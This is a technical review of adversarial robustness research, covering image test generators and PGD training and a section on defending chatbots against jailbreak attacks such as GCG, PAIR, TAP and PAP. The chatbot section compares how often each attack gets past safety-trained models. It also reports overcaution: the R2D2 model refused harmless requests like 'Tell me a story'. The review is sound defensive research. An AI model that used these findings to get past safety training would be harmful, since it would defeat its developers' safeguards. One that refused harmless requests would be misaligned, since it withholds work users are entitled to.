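The weight $\kappa$ can differ between layers, so a blue car can take on the colour of a white truck but keep its own shape. An evolutionary search chooses the weights, using up to 15,000 predictions for each image. Mimicry keeps much closer than SINVAD to the boundary it is meant to test. On ten ImageNet classes, the original class had dropped out of the network's top two labels for only 7% of Mimicry's images, compared with 59% of SINVAD's.

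Merabishvili and colleagues added truncation, which pulls a code towards the average code, making the image more typical of its class. On CIFAR-10, 275 seeds without truncation yielded 13 failing images that people accepted as valid. With codes pulled halfway to the average, 118 seeds yielded 16 such images. The counts are small, but they suggest that testers can find failures without looking for strange images.

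LATTE, the tool in *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*, generates tests without a step-by-step search. It moves a seed image's latent code 30% of the way towards the code of an image from another class, replaces the result with the nearest entries in a learned codebook, and decodes those entries into a test image. It uses thousands of these target images, so it covers many directions quickly. On a CIFAR-10 network, LATTE took 9.6 seconds to make and run 10,000 tests, while Mimicry took 41.8 seconds.

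LATTE also found more failures than Mimicry on every network in the study, but it counts any changed prediction as a failure. The paper checks closeness to the seed using another network's features rather than human judgements, and moving an input towards another class can easily change its true label. The counts are also uncertain, since the paper reports 2,875 failures for LeNet-5 in one place and over 4,300 in another, apparently at the same setting.

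In *Generating Latent Space-Aware Test Cases for Neural Networks using Gradient-Based Search* (2025), Speth, Jasper and colleagues ran PGD on the 16-number codes of a generator for German traffic signs. The tested network misclassified 76% of the resulting images, compared with 8% of images from random codes. The rate was 99.9% for the "bicycles crossing" sign and 2.6% for "no entry". An engineer can use differences that large to identify which classes need more training data, provided that the generator draws all the signs equally well. The same type of generator produced only blurred images for CIFAR-100.

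### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have run SINVAD, Mimicry, LATTE or a similar gradient-free tool on adversarially trained networks, or measured how many of the failures found by such a tool are repaired by PGD training. Nor does any study seem to have retrained a network on the valid failures from one of these tools and then tested it on new ones. The 2024 comparison by Maryam and colleagues, which used the same genetic search with three families of image generator, also tested only ordinary networks.

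The nearest evidence comes from research on attacks. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (2018) describes an attack on two MNIST networks with certified defences, which prove that no pixel change within a given radius can fool the network on a particular image. The stronger defence certified 94.2% of the test images at a radius of 0.1. The attack nevertheless produced 1,000 misclassified images for each digit. It generates new images instead of altering the certified ones, so the proofs still hold. The result shows that a guarantee about small pixel changes implies little about new images of the same digits.

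Training on generated changes looks more promising. Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2019) report in *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* that adversarial training on their generated images improved performance on clean images, which PGD training usually reduces. In *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness* (2020), adversarial training on StyleGAN codes improved both clean accuracy and resistance to attacks on the codes, but the network still failed under pixel attacks. The training examples came from an attack on the codes, so the results don't show how well such a network would handle failures found by a gradient-free search.

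Filling the gap would take little computing. An experimenter could follow the protocol for measuring a repair and run Mimicry on an ordinary network and a PGD-trained one, changing only the shape layers in one run and only the texture or colour layers in others. If the 2020 results reflect the networks and not the gradient search, the PGD-trained network should fail more often than the ordinary one when the shape changes and less often when the texture does. Until someone runs this experiment, engineers have no good reason to expect PGD training to repair failures of shape, position or background.

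## Language models trained against gradient-found attacks

Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, and an attack is any wording that gets a harmful answer anyway. Since 2024, several teams have trained language models against attacks found with gradients, then tested whether the models also resist prompts written by people or by other language models.

### Why text has no small gradient step

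A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. Its first layer replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers learned in training. The loss has a gradient with respect to an embedding, as it does with respect to a pixel, but changing an embedding along that gradient rarely produces the embedding of another token.

Suppose each embedding has only two numbers, with "cat" at (1.0, 0.2) and "dog" at (0.8, 0.6). A gradient step might move "cat" to (0.9, 0.3). No token has that embedding, so nobody can type it. Rounding to the nearest token gives "cat" again, which undoes the step. Making a pixel slightly brighter, by contrast, still produces an image that anyone can display.

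Researchers use two substitutes. The first searches over real tokens, using the gradient to pick replacements that might work and then running the model on many candidates to see which ones do. The best-known version is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). The second runs PGD on the embeddings themselves, without trying to produce readable text.

### Training with each kind of attack

In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model, R2D2, against GCG. A single GCG attack took about 20 minutes on one graphics card, which was too slow to run from scratch at every training step, so they kept a pool of 180 attacks and slightly improved a few of them at each step using the model's current weights. The training made the harmful answer less likely and a fixed refusal more likely. It also included ordinary conversations to keep the model useful.

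Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, attacked the embeddings instead. Their method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), takes ten PGD steps per example. For Mistral-7B, each token's embedding could move by 5% of the average embedding length. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, write the objective in a form equivalent to

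$$\min_\theta\ \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p_\theta(y_{\text{harm}} \mid e(x)+\delta^*)}{p_\theta(y_{\text{safe}} \mid e(x)+\delta^*)}\right] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big],$$

where $e(x)$ is the list of embeddings for a harmful request and $\delta^*$ is the allowed change that makes the harmful answer most likely. The first term favours the refusal over the harmful answer, with a weight of $\alpha$. The second preserves the answers to ordinary requests.

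Xhonneux and colleagues count 2,570 passes through the model for one of R2D2's adversarial examples and 20 for one of theirs. They calculate that a whole R2D2 training run takes at least 299 times as much computation as theirs. However, that figure assumes 2,000 training steps for R2D2, while Mazeika and colleagues report 500. The difference in dollars is also smaller. *MixAT* (2025) estimates that training costs $192 for R2D2 and $20 for CAT. Efficiency remains the main argument for using embeddings, and *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) still gives it as the reason.

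### Attacks written without gradients

Mazeika and colleagues compared R2D2 with Zephyr 7B, which has the same base model. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded. In PAIR and TAP, another language model repeatedly rewords the request based on the target's answers. PAP also rewords requests, but with less computation.

| Attack | Uses gradients? | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 |
|---|---|---|---|
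| GCG | Yes | 69.5 | 5.5 |
| AutoPrompt | Yes | 60.5 | 5.5 |
| Prompts written by people | No | 66.0 | 13.6 |
| PAP | No | 32.9 | 24.3 |
| PAIR | No | 58.8 | 48.0 |
| TAP | No | 66.5 | 60.8 |

The success rate fell by 92% for GCG but by only 9% for TAP. R2D2 seems to have learned to recognise the original wording of a request, which GCG and the human-written prompts keep but TAP changes. TAP also adapts to the model under attack, but that doesn't fully explain the difference, because TAP prompts prepared against other models still succeeded 54.3% of the time.

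The comparison probably overstates the benefit of adversarial training, because Zephyr's developers had not trained it to avoid harmful answers. R2D2 also refused far more harmful requests when no attack was used, and ordinary refusal training might have achieved much of that. Xhonneux and colleagues ran a control for a variant of their own method, using the same training without the embedding attacks. It changed GCG's success rate by at most 2.5 percentage points. They didn't repeat the control with PAIR.

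CAT shows a similar split between GCG and PAIR. The first four rows below come from Xhonneux and colleagues and the last three from *MixAT*. All figures are percentages of 40 harmful requests.

| Model | GCG before | GCG after CAT | PAIR before | PAIR after CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 70.0 | 5.0 | 27.5 | 15.0 |
| Phi-3-mini | 25.0 | 5.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 87.5 | 17.5 | 90.0 | 77.5 |
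| Zephyr-7B | 75.0 | 5.0 | 87.5 | 10.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 47.5 | 7.5 | 67.5 | 70.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 70.0 | 5.0 | 82.5 | 72.5 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 70.0 | 12.5 | 97.5 | 65.0 |

GCG's success rate fell by at least 80% on every model. PAIR's fell by less than half on every model except Zephyr, and the Zephyr result is unstable. *MixAT* reports three runs of PAIR on the published CAT version of Zephyr, which succeeded on 42.5%, 17.5% and 5% of requests.

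Xhonneux and colleagues conclude that robustness to embedding attacks extends to attacks in real text. This is clearly true for GCG but overstates the results for PAIR. Their best evidence comes from CAPO, a variant that uses the same embedding attack but a different loss, which compares the model's answers with those of the original model. On Phi-3-mini, CAPO reduced PAIR's success rate from 40% to zero, while CAT had no effect. The choice of loss can therefore matter as much as the choice of attack, though nobody has shown the same result across many models.

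Testing with old attacks also makes a repair look better than it is, as it does with images. *MixAT* reports that PAIR prompts written against the original Zephyr worked on a CAT-trained copy for 15% of requests, while new prompts written against the copy worked for 55%.

### Combining rewording with embedding attacks

MixAT runs PGD on the embeddings of requests that another model has reworded in about half of the training batches, and on the embeddings of plain requests in the rest. The MixAT paper also introduces a stricter measure, which counts a request as a failure if any attack in the test succeeds. The table shows the results for Zephyr-7B in per cent. Its last column comes from XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests designed to reveal needless refusals.

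| Training | GCG | PAIR | PAP | Written by people | Any of seven attacks | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 85.0 | 97.5 | 87.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.8 |
| R2D2 | 0.0 | 7.5 | 65.0 | 45.0 | 77.5 | 33.6 |
| CAT | 5.0 | 42.5 | 40.0 | 5.0 | 70.0 | 50.8 |
| Reworded requests only | 55.0 | 15.0 | 2.5 | 57.5 | 77.5 | 94.0 |
| MixAT | 12.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 15.0 | 74.0 |
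| MixAT with some GCG | 2.5 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 56.4 |

Training on reworded requests leaves the model open to GCG, and training on GCG leaves it open to PAP. Yan and colleagues found the same failure in both directions with DeepHunter and PGD. For the language model, however, combining the two kinds of training works well, and better than alternating between them, which left 22.5% of requests open to at least one attack. Adding GCG attacks closes most of the remaining gap but raises the estimated cost from about $11 to $80.

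The attacks must also be updated as the model trains. Generating them all once, against the original weights, raised the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeded from 12.5% to 25% for Zephyr and from 25% to 52.5% for Llama 3 8B.

With 40 requests, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 15 points. MixAT's advantage is far larger than that. MixAT also did better on 240 requests tested without GCG, where at least one attack succeeded on 6.7% of requests for MixAT and 56.2% for CAT.

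### The cost in refused harmless requests

A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so these rates mean little without a measure of needless refusals. Mazeika and colleagues reported a modest loss on a conversation benchmark, where R2D2 scored 6.0 and a comparable Mistral model scored 6.5. Xhonneux and colleagues wrote 40 harmless requests in the same commanding style as the harmful ones, and R2D2 answered only 42.5% of them. It refused "Tell me a story" but agreed when asked politely. Polite phrasing also got it to comply with harmful requests. R2D2 had evidently learned to refuse requests based on their style as well as their content.

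The CAT-trained Zephyr answered nearly all of these 40 requests, but the CAT-trained Phi-3-mini answered only 65%, down from 97.5%. On XSTest, which is harder, the share of harmless requests that Llama 3 8B answered fell from 98% to 48.4% with CAT and to 40% with MixAT. The share answered also varies by chance between training runs. Three Zephyr models trained with MixAT answered 88.4%, 74% and 62.8%, although they were equally resistant to attack.

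An engineer can reduce the loss of usefulness after training. CAT and MixAT store the changes from training as a separate adjustment to the original weights, and multiplying this adjustment by a number below 1 weakens it. On Zephyr, *MixAT* reports that multipliers between 0.5 and 1 kept good robustness with little loss of usefulness.

### New attacks in 2026

Counting a failure whenever any attack succeeds still misses failures that none of the listed attacks find. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) tested earlier defences with natural-language prompts that a diffusion language model generated without using the tested model's gradients. These are their results for Llama 3 8B, as the percentage of 100 harmful requests on which an attack succeeded.

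| Training | GCG | PAIR | Diffusion-written prompts | Any of five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39 | 30 | 98 | 100 |
| CAT | 4 | 13 | 88 | 88 |
| MixAT with some GCG | 4 | 3 | 77 | 77 |
| Diffusion-written prompts only | 20 | 13 | 23 | 88 |
| Diffusion-written prompts and CAT | 8 | 8 | 32 | 36 |

MixAT withstood every familiar attack in this test but failed on most requests when the prompts came from a new source. Hu and colleagues attribute this to a gap in the training data. Adversarial training searches close to each training request, but people can phrase the same request in many ways that aren't close to any of them.

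The remedy in the last row trains on diffusion-written prompts and attacks the embeddings of those prompts. Raising the number of prompts per harmful request from 1 to 16 reduced the success of diffusion-written attacks from 54% to 22%. But sixteen prompts that rarely worked on the original model gave less protection than a single effective one. The same generator wrote the training prompts and the later attacks, so the 36% in the last row is weak evidence of how well the model would resist a new source of prompts. The share of XSTest requests that the model answered fell from 66% to 46.4%, the same as with CAT.

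In *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026) give more weight during training to the attacks that the model handles worst. Each example's weight is proportional to $\exp(L/\tau)$, where $L$ is its loss and $\tau$ controls how strongly the method favours hard examples. With losses of 1 and 3 and $\tau = 1$, the harder example gets 88% of the weight. On Mistral-7B, the average attack success rate fell from 10% with CAT to under 6% with this method. On Llama 3 8B, one version reduced the rate to 0%, but the model answered only 65% of simple harmless requests. The tests covered plain requests, human-written prompts, GCG and AutoDAN, which evolves human-written prompts automatically. They did not include PAIR or TAP, the attacks that had exposed the weaknesses of R2D2 and CAT.

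### Where the parallel with images breaks

For images, comparing a failing test's distance from its seed with the training radius gives some idea of whether adversarial training might repair the failure. Text has no agreed distance measure for this comparison. Adding "not" to a sentence reverses its meaning, while a complete rewording can preserve it. The embedding radius doesn't help, because it compares only prompts with the same number of tokens, so a longer rewording lies outside the perturbation set however large the radius is. Hu and colleagues use no radius and limit only the number of attack steps.

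Fu and Wang offer a partial theory of why training against embedding attacks also protects against attacks in real text. For a simplified model that solves regression problems, they prove an upper limit on error under attack that falls as the training radius grows. The proof covers attacks that alter the last part of the input, which resemble GCG much more than rewording.

The goal of the training also differs. Mazeika and colleagues point out that an image attack is supposed to preserve the picture's meaning, so the network should keep its answer. An attack on a chatbot can use any input, and the training restricts what the model may output. There is therefore no correct label to carry over from an original (seed) input to the attack prompt, and a person or a program has to judge each answer.

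That grader is usually another language model. HarmBench's grader agreed with people on 93% of about 600 answers, compared with 70% for a simple search for refusal phrases. Xhonneux and colleagues still found several harmful answers that it had marked as safe. Models that rank or score text avoid part of this problem, because an attack's effect shows directly in the score. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) studies these models and tests whether training them against some attacks also protects them from others.

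Success rates are hard to compare between papers because graders, requests and attack settings differ. PAIR succeeded against the original Llama 3 8B on 67.5% of requests in *MixAT* and on 30% in the study by Hu and colleagues. Its published success rates against R2D2 are 48% from Mazeika's team, 7.5% in *MixAT*, and both 40% and 60% in different parts of the paper by Xhonneux and colleagues. An engineer choosing between defences should therefore compare them within one study, or run the same attacks and grader on each.

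## Finding out why a repair is incomplete

When failing tests survive adversarial training, what to try next depends on why they survived. Training longer may help if the network never learned to resist PGD, but not if the failures lie where PGD doesn't search. There are five main explanations. The generator may make changes that gradient methods can't make, or its search may find different failures from theirs. The failures may lie outside the perturbation set. Resisting one kind of change may conflict with resisting another. Finally, the retraining may have failed or made the network less accurate in general. Most published results fit several of these explanations, so the most useful evidence comes from cases where the explanations predict different results.

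### Changes that gradient methods can't make

Yan and colleagues conclude that retraining protects a network only against images altered with the strategy used in retraining. Yang and colleagues recast this in terms of differentiability, classing changes to contrast, brightness, noise and individual pixels as differentiable, and translation, scaling, shearing, rotation and blur as non-differentiable. The idea is appealing because PGD at its usual radius can't rotate a digit.

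A simple blur is differentiable, so a lack of differentiability isn't the obstacle. The blur replaces each pixel with the average of itself and its two neighbours, which turns the row (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) into (0, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0). Each new value is a weighted sum of old ones, so the blur is linear in the pixels and its gradient consists of the weights.

Shifts and rotations also have gradients. Moving a row to the right by a fraction $t$ of a pixel gives

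$$x'_i = (1-t)\,x_i + t\,x_{i-1}, \qquad \frac{dx'_i}{dt} = x_{i-1} - x_i.$$

A shift of half a pixel turns the same row into (0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0), and the derivative is the rate at which each pixel brightens or dims as the shift grows. Rotation works the same way in two dimensions. Engstrom and colleagues used these derivatives to calculate how the loss changes with the angle. This gave their search a gradient to follow, although the search often got stuck.

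"Non-differentiable" therefore means "not made by PGD on separate pixels", and which images fit that description depends on the radius. Any altered image $x'$ equals $x + \delta$ with $\delta = x' - x$, so changing separate pixels could produce a rotated or blurred copy of any image if $\delta$ were unlimited. When $\delta$ is limited, PGD can produce only the copies for which $\delta$ lies in the perturbation set. The explanation then becomes a claim about the region that training covers.

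Taken literally, it also wrongly predicts that PGD training will repair failures caused by contrast and brightness better than failures caused by blur. On CIFAR-10, Yin and colleagues found that PGD training raised accuracy on Gaussian blur and lowered it on contrast and brightness.

### A different search

Yang and colleagues conclude from their experiment that the two methods uncover different defects even when they use the same image changes. This could well be true in principle, because a search for new neuron activations and a search for high loss may lead to different inputs, and fixing the failures on one set of inputs need not fix those on the other.

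Their experiment doesn't isolate the search, though, because the types of change and their distances also differed. PGD changes each pixel separately, while a brightness change shifts all of them by the same amount. Yang's team set the radius for gradient-based attacks at 0.3 for MNIST, 16/255 for CIFAR-10 and for EuroSAT's satellite images, and 8/255 for SVHN. DeepHunter's default limit on pixel values is 0.2, and they report no tighter limit for the differentiable half. A brightness change of 0.2 is within the MNIST radius, but it is 3.2 times the radius for CIFAR-10 and EuroSAT and 6.4 times the radius for SVHN.

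If distance determines which failures get repaired, PGD training should repair many of the differentiable failures on MNIST and few on the other datasets. Only three of the study's 13 networks were for MNIST, so a single test across all 13 could easily fail to show this difference.

A fairer comparison keeps the region fixed and changes only the search. Square Attack allows this because it stays within the radius but uses no gradients. It starts by adding vertical stripes that raise or lower pixels by the full radius, then picks a square at a random position, tries a new change there, and keeps it if the loss rises (Andriushchenko et al., *Square Attack*, 2019). The squares shrink on a fixed schedule, and every step uses the largest change allowed (*Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis*, 2022).

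The search is strong. With a radius of 0.05, it fooled three ordinary ImageNet networks on at least 99.7% of the images they had classified correctly. For one of them, a VGG-16, the median number of queries was one, so the stripes alone fooled it on at least half of the images.

Andriushchenko's team also attacked the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained with PGD at a radius of 0.3. The table gives the network's accuracy under searches with and without gradients, in two regions.

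| Search | Inside the perturbation set (no pixel changes by more than 0.3) | Partly outside it (Euclidean distance up to 2.5) |
|---|---|---|
| With gradients | 88.13% | 36.0% |
| Without gradients (Square Attack) | 88.25% | 2.4% |

Inside the perturbation set, PGD training protected the network about equally well against gradient-based search and Square Attack, which uses no gradients. The difference was only 0.12 points, which is strong evidence that searching without gradients isn't enough by itself to defeat the repair. Square Attack is guided by the loss rather than neuron coverage, but a coverage-guided search of the same region would probably do no better, because the strongest known attacks found no failures there for about 88% of the images.

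### Failures that gradients can't find

Outside the perturbation set, the choice of search matters a great deal. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, found the reason by inspecting the first layer of a PGD-trained MNIST network. Three of its filters dominate the rest, and one of these has an output of roughly

$$\max\big(0,\ 0.6\,(x - 0.3)\big)$$

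for a pixel of brightness $x$. Most pixels in a digit are black, with a brightness of 0. Raising one to 0.3 leaves the output at zero, which is why the network resists the attacks it trained on. Raising it to 0.8 gives an output of 0.3. But the gradient at the starting point is zero, so PGD has nothing to follow. This is the kind of cut-off that could explain Zhang and colleagues' results with grey backgrounds.

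Tramèr and Boneh compared several attacks on an ordinary MNIST network and one trained with PGD at a radius of 0.3. Some attacks limited the sum of all pixel changes (the $\ell_1$ distance) to 10, and others limited the Euclidean distance to 2. These are the networks' accuracies in per cent.

| Limit | Attack | Uses gradients? | Ordinary network | PGD-trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of changes | SLIDE | Yes | 13.0 | 66.9 |
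| Sum of changes | Pointwise Attack | No | 72.1 | 15.0 |
| Sum of changes | Best of three attacks on each image | – | 12.4 | 12.1 |
| Euclidean distance | PGD | Yes | 11.0 | 78.1 |
| Euclidean distance | Boundary Attack | No | 31.0 | 14.0 |
| Euclidean distance | Best of three attacks on each image | – | 8.5 | 11.3 |

PGD training hardly changed accuracy under the combined attacks. It mainly changed which search could find the failures. An engineer who tested only with gradient-based attacks would therefore report an excellent repair, while one who used only gradient-free attacks would report serious harm. Other test generators can mislead in the same way. After retraining, a generator that ignores gradients may find more failures even if the network is no more fragile than before, and one that relies on gradients may find far fewer although the failures are still there.

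### Failures outside the perturbation set

The min-max argument covers only changes inside the set, so protection should weaken when tests leave it, whatever search produced them.

With the same Euclidean limit of 2.5, Mądry's network kept 94.9% accuracy under SignHunter, another attack without gradients, but only 2.4% under Square Attack. SignHunter spreads its change evenly over the 784 pixels, so each one moves by $2.5/\sqrt{784} \approx 0.09$, well within the radius of 0.3. Square Attack can concentrate the same Euclidean distance on fewer pixels and push them past 0.3. It could even change six pixels from black to white, a distance of $\sqrt{6} \approx 2.4$.

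SignHunter and Square Attack both search without gradients and have the same Euclidean limit, so the most important difference between them is whether their changes stay inside the perturbation set. SignHunter is also a weaker search, but that can't explain a gap of 92 points, because inside the set it left accuracy only about 3 points higher than Square Attack did.

The comparison also shows that failures outside the set need not involve larger changes overall. They are outside it because training did not include their pattern of change. If PGD moves every pixel of a digit by 0.3, the Euclidean distance is $0.3 \times 28 = 8.4$, more than three times Square Attack's limit.

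The explanation also fits results from gradient-based searches. Dunn and colleagues used gradients to alter the features of generated images, but adversarially trained ImageNet networks classified only about a quarter of the resulting images correctly.

Adversarial training can still reduce failures outside the set. Tramèr and Boneh trained a CIFAR-10 network with PGD at a radius of 4/255, then attacked it with a limit on the sum of the changes. Accuracy rose from 29.6% to 52.7% under the Pointwise Attack, and from 0% to 17.6% under the strongest gradient-based attack, compared with 71.0% under PGD inside the training radius. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019), which presents a rival training method, warns that accuracies like these could be lower with random restarts. But Tramèr and Boneh report using 20 restarts on CIFAR-10 and 40 on MNIST.

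A repair may fail because the change lies outside the perturbation set used in training, but some changes can lie far outside the set and still be handled better afterward. Adversarial training usually improves accuracy on small photographs with added noise and usually reduces accuracy on images with fog, even though both changes can lie far outside the set. Predicting the result for a particular change also requires knowing which features the network learned to use or ignore.

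### Conflicts between kinds of robustness

Perhaps no amount of training could make one network resist both pixel attacks and rotations. Tramèr and Boneh prove that such conflicts can occur, using a simple model with one strong feature and many weak ones. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the features are

$$x_0 = \begin{cases} y & \text{with probability } p_0 \\ -y & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad x_1, \dots, x_d \sim \mathcal{N}(y\eta, 1), \qquad \eta = \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

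If $d = 400$ and $\alpha = 2$, then $\eta = 0.1$. A single weak feature is almost useless, because its standard deviation is ten times the size of its average. But the sum of all 400 has an average of $40y$ and a standard deviation of 20, so its sign gives the right label 97.7% of the time. A classifier can rely on this sum, on the strong feature, or on both.

A spread-out attack may change every feature by up to $2\eta = 0.2$. It subtracts $0.2y$ from each weak feature, which moves their average from $0.1y$ to $-0.1y$, the value the opposite label would produce. A concentrated attack may change the features by a total of 2. It uses all of this on the strong feature, flipping it from $+1$ to $-1$ or the reverse. Applying the same total change to the weak features would shift their sum by only 2, which is small compared with 40.

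The proof uses two types of mixed input. In type A, the strong feature looks like label $+1$ and the weak features look like label $-1$. Such an input can come from an example with label $+1$ after the spread-out attack, or from one with label $-1$ after the concentrated attack. The two cases have identical distributions, so no classifier can tell them apart, although their correct labels differ. Type B reverses the signs, and the same problem arises.

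Let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the probabilities that a classifier answers $+1$ on each type. Its accuracies under the two attacks are

$$\mathrm{acc}_{\text{spread}} = \tfrac12(p_A + 1 - p_B), \qquad \mathrm{acc}_{\text{concentrated}} = \tfrac12(p_B + 1 - p_A).$$

A classifier's accuracies under the two attacks add up to at most 1, so a classifier with 90% accuracy under one attack has at most 10% under the other. Its average error across the two is at least one half, which is no better than guessing.

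A second theorem covers rotations and shifts. The features now form a grid, and the strong feature varies randomly around $y$ with standard deviation $1/\alpha$. A rotation or shift can move the strong feature to any of $N$ positions, where it is hard to pick out among the noisy weak features. A classifier can ignore all $N$ positions and rely on the remaining weak features, but then the spread-out attack defeats it. Tramèr and Boneh prove that the average error is at least $\tfrac12 - O(1/\sqrt{N})$, a bound that approaches one half as $N$ grows.

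Shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction give $N = 7 \times 7 = 49$. With $\alpha = 2$ and at least 200 weak features, one classifier can limit its error to 8% against the pixel attack, and another can limit its error to 5% against shifts. The researchers estimate numerically that any single classifier must have an average error of about 42.5% or more across the two attacks.

The conflict between defending against different attacks is much smaller on real images. Tramèr and Boneh tried a pixel attack and a rotation and shift on each image, and trained networks on whichever was worse. On MNIST, the resulting network classified 83.8% of images correctly under both, compared with at most 91.4% if there were no conflict. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 65.7% and 71.0%. The conflict lowered accuracy by at most about 8 percentage points on MNIST and 5 on CIFAR-10.

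The trade-off between robustness to pixel attacks and robustness to rotations is far too small to explain why the failures remained. The CIFAR-10 network trained only on pixel attacks (PGD) had about 9% accuracy under the worst rotation and shift, while the one trained on both had at least 65.7%. Most of the failures were therefore repairable, but PGD training didn't include rotated images. Kamath and colleagues found a steeper trade-off when they trained for rotations of up to 180 degrees, so the trade-off may matter more when the range of changes is wide.

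A network trained on each kind of change separately can still fail when the changes are combined, as they often are in DeepHunter's tests. Tramèr and Boneh tested combinations by splitting the allowance between two kinds of change, for example using half the rotation range and half the pixel radius. On these combinations, the accuracy of networks trained on both kinds fell from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST and from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10.

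### Failed training or lost accuracy

A repair can look incomplete because the training went badly or made the network less accurate in general. Both problems may have affected Yan and colleagues' results. Their MNIST networks stayed weak against PGD, and their SVHN networks lost about as much accuracy on clean images as on the images DeepHunter generated.

This is not the whole explanation, because training can succeed with little loss of clean accuracy and still leave failures unrepaired. Tramèr and Boneh's PGD-trained MNIST network had 99.1% clean accuracy, only 0.3 points below the ordinary network, and about 91% accuracy under pixel attacks. But its accuracy under the worst rotation and shift was 0.2%, compared with 0% for the ordinary network. On CIFAR-10, PGD training raised accuracy under the worst rotation and shift only from 5.9% to about 9%, and lowered clean accuracy by 3.7 points.

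This worst-case test is harsher than DeepHunter's. Even so, good training isn't enough. Poor training probably explains some of the losses in Yan's table, but not why there was no large repair.

### A hint from the training radius

One pattern in Yan's results favours the perturbation set as the explanation. PGD training helped slightly on MNIST, where the radius was 0.3, but not on SVHN, where the radius was 8/255. DeepHunter's changes to pixel values mostly fit within the MNIST radius, but the larger ones far exceed the SVHN radius.

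This comparison can't isolate the effect of the training radius, because too much else differed between the datasets. The MNIST networks had different architectures, lost less clean accuracy and were the least resistant to PGD. The CIFAR-10 networks were also trained at 8/255, but after allowing for their lost clean accuracy, they gained about as much on DeepHunter's images as the MNIST networks did. A proper test needs networks trained at several radii on one dataset.

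### How much a network accepts as a cat

A more general account of why adversarial training falls short comes from Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They study the set of all images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. To sample it, they start from random noise and follow the gradient until the network is confident that the image shows, say, a cat. They then estimate in how many directions the samples vary:

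$$d = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2},$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the variance in direction $j$. Equal variances in three directions give $d = 3$, while variances of 4, 1 and 1 give $36/18 = 2$.

For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, $d$ was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. Nearly all the images that the network classifies as cats look like noise to a person. The set of these images extends in so many directions that it passes close to almost every other image, so a small change to an image is enough to move it into the set. Across 18 networks, those with higher accuracy under pixel attacks tended to have a lower $d$, but even the most robust had a $d$ of about 250.

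These results suggest that adversarial training still leaves an enormous number of images that a network confidently misjudges, even when it scores well under attack. The link between $d$ and robustness is less certain than the paper implies. Robust networks are typically only 60% to 70% confident on photographs they classify correctly, so the 90% threshold selects a more extreme set for them than for ordinary networks, which alone might lower $d$. One network also had 43% accuracy under attack even though its set of "frogs" had a $d$ of 3,016, close to the maximum.

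The paper also provides little evidence about rotated or brightened photographs. It measures errors in which a network accepts an image it should reject. Failing to recognize a rotated cat is the opposite error, and a network could reject every noise image and still make it.

### A quick check on the surviving failures

An engineer can get a rough diagnosis without any new training. For each test $x'$ that still fails, fade the change until it just fits within the training radius:

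$$x_s = x + s\,(x' - x), \qquad s = \frac{\varepsilon}{\max_i |x'_i - x_i|}.$$

For a photograph brightened by 0.2 and a radius of 8/255, $s$ is about 0.16, so the faded version is only 0.031 brighter than the seed. Fading a rotated digit produces the original with a faint rotated copy on top.

The next step is to run the retrained network on the seed, the faded version and the full test. If the seed now fails, the network has lost accuracy on ordinary images. If the seed passes but the faded version fails, training is incomplete within its perturbation set, and better PGD training may help. If both pass and only the full test fails, the failure probably lies outside the region that training protects. If 75 of 100 surviving failures are of this last kind, more PGD training at the same radius is unlikely to help much.

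### An experiment to separate the explanations

The quick check can't separate the kind of change from the search that found it. A controlled experiment could, using one dataset and one architecture:

1. **Train the networks.** Continue training an ordinary network in six ways: on ordinary images as a control, with PGD at radii of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, on rotated images, and on both rotated images and PGD examples. Repeat and check the training as in the protocol for measuring a repair.
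2. **Fix the changes and distances.** Use brightness, blur and rotation, and fade each one so that the largest pixel change is 2/255, 4/255, 8/255, 16/255 or 32/255. Add full-strength rotations as a separate group.
3. **Search in two ways.** For every change and distance, search the original network once by neuron coverage and once by loss, with the same seeds and the same number of images. For rotations, also try a full grid of angles. A fairly coarse grid is enough: in tests by Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml, a much finer one of 7,500 combinations lowered accuracy only slightly further.
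4. **Measure the repair.** Subtract the control's repair rate from that of each trained network, then repeat the searches on the retrained networks with unused seeds.

The explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Gradient methods can't make the change | At equal distances, blur and rotation failures survive more often than brightness failures |
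| The search finds different failures | For the same change and distance, failures found by coverage survive more often than those found by loss |
| The failures lie outside the perturbation set | The repair rate drops beyond the training radius, and the drop moves when the radius changes |
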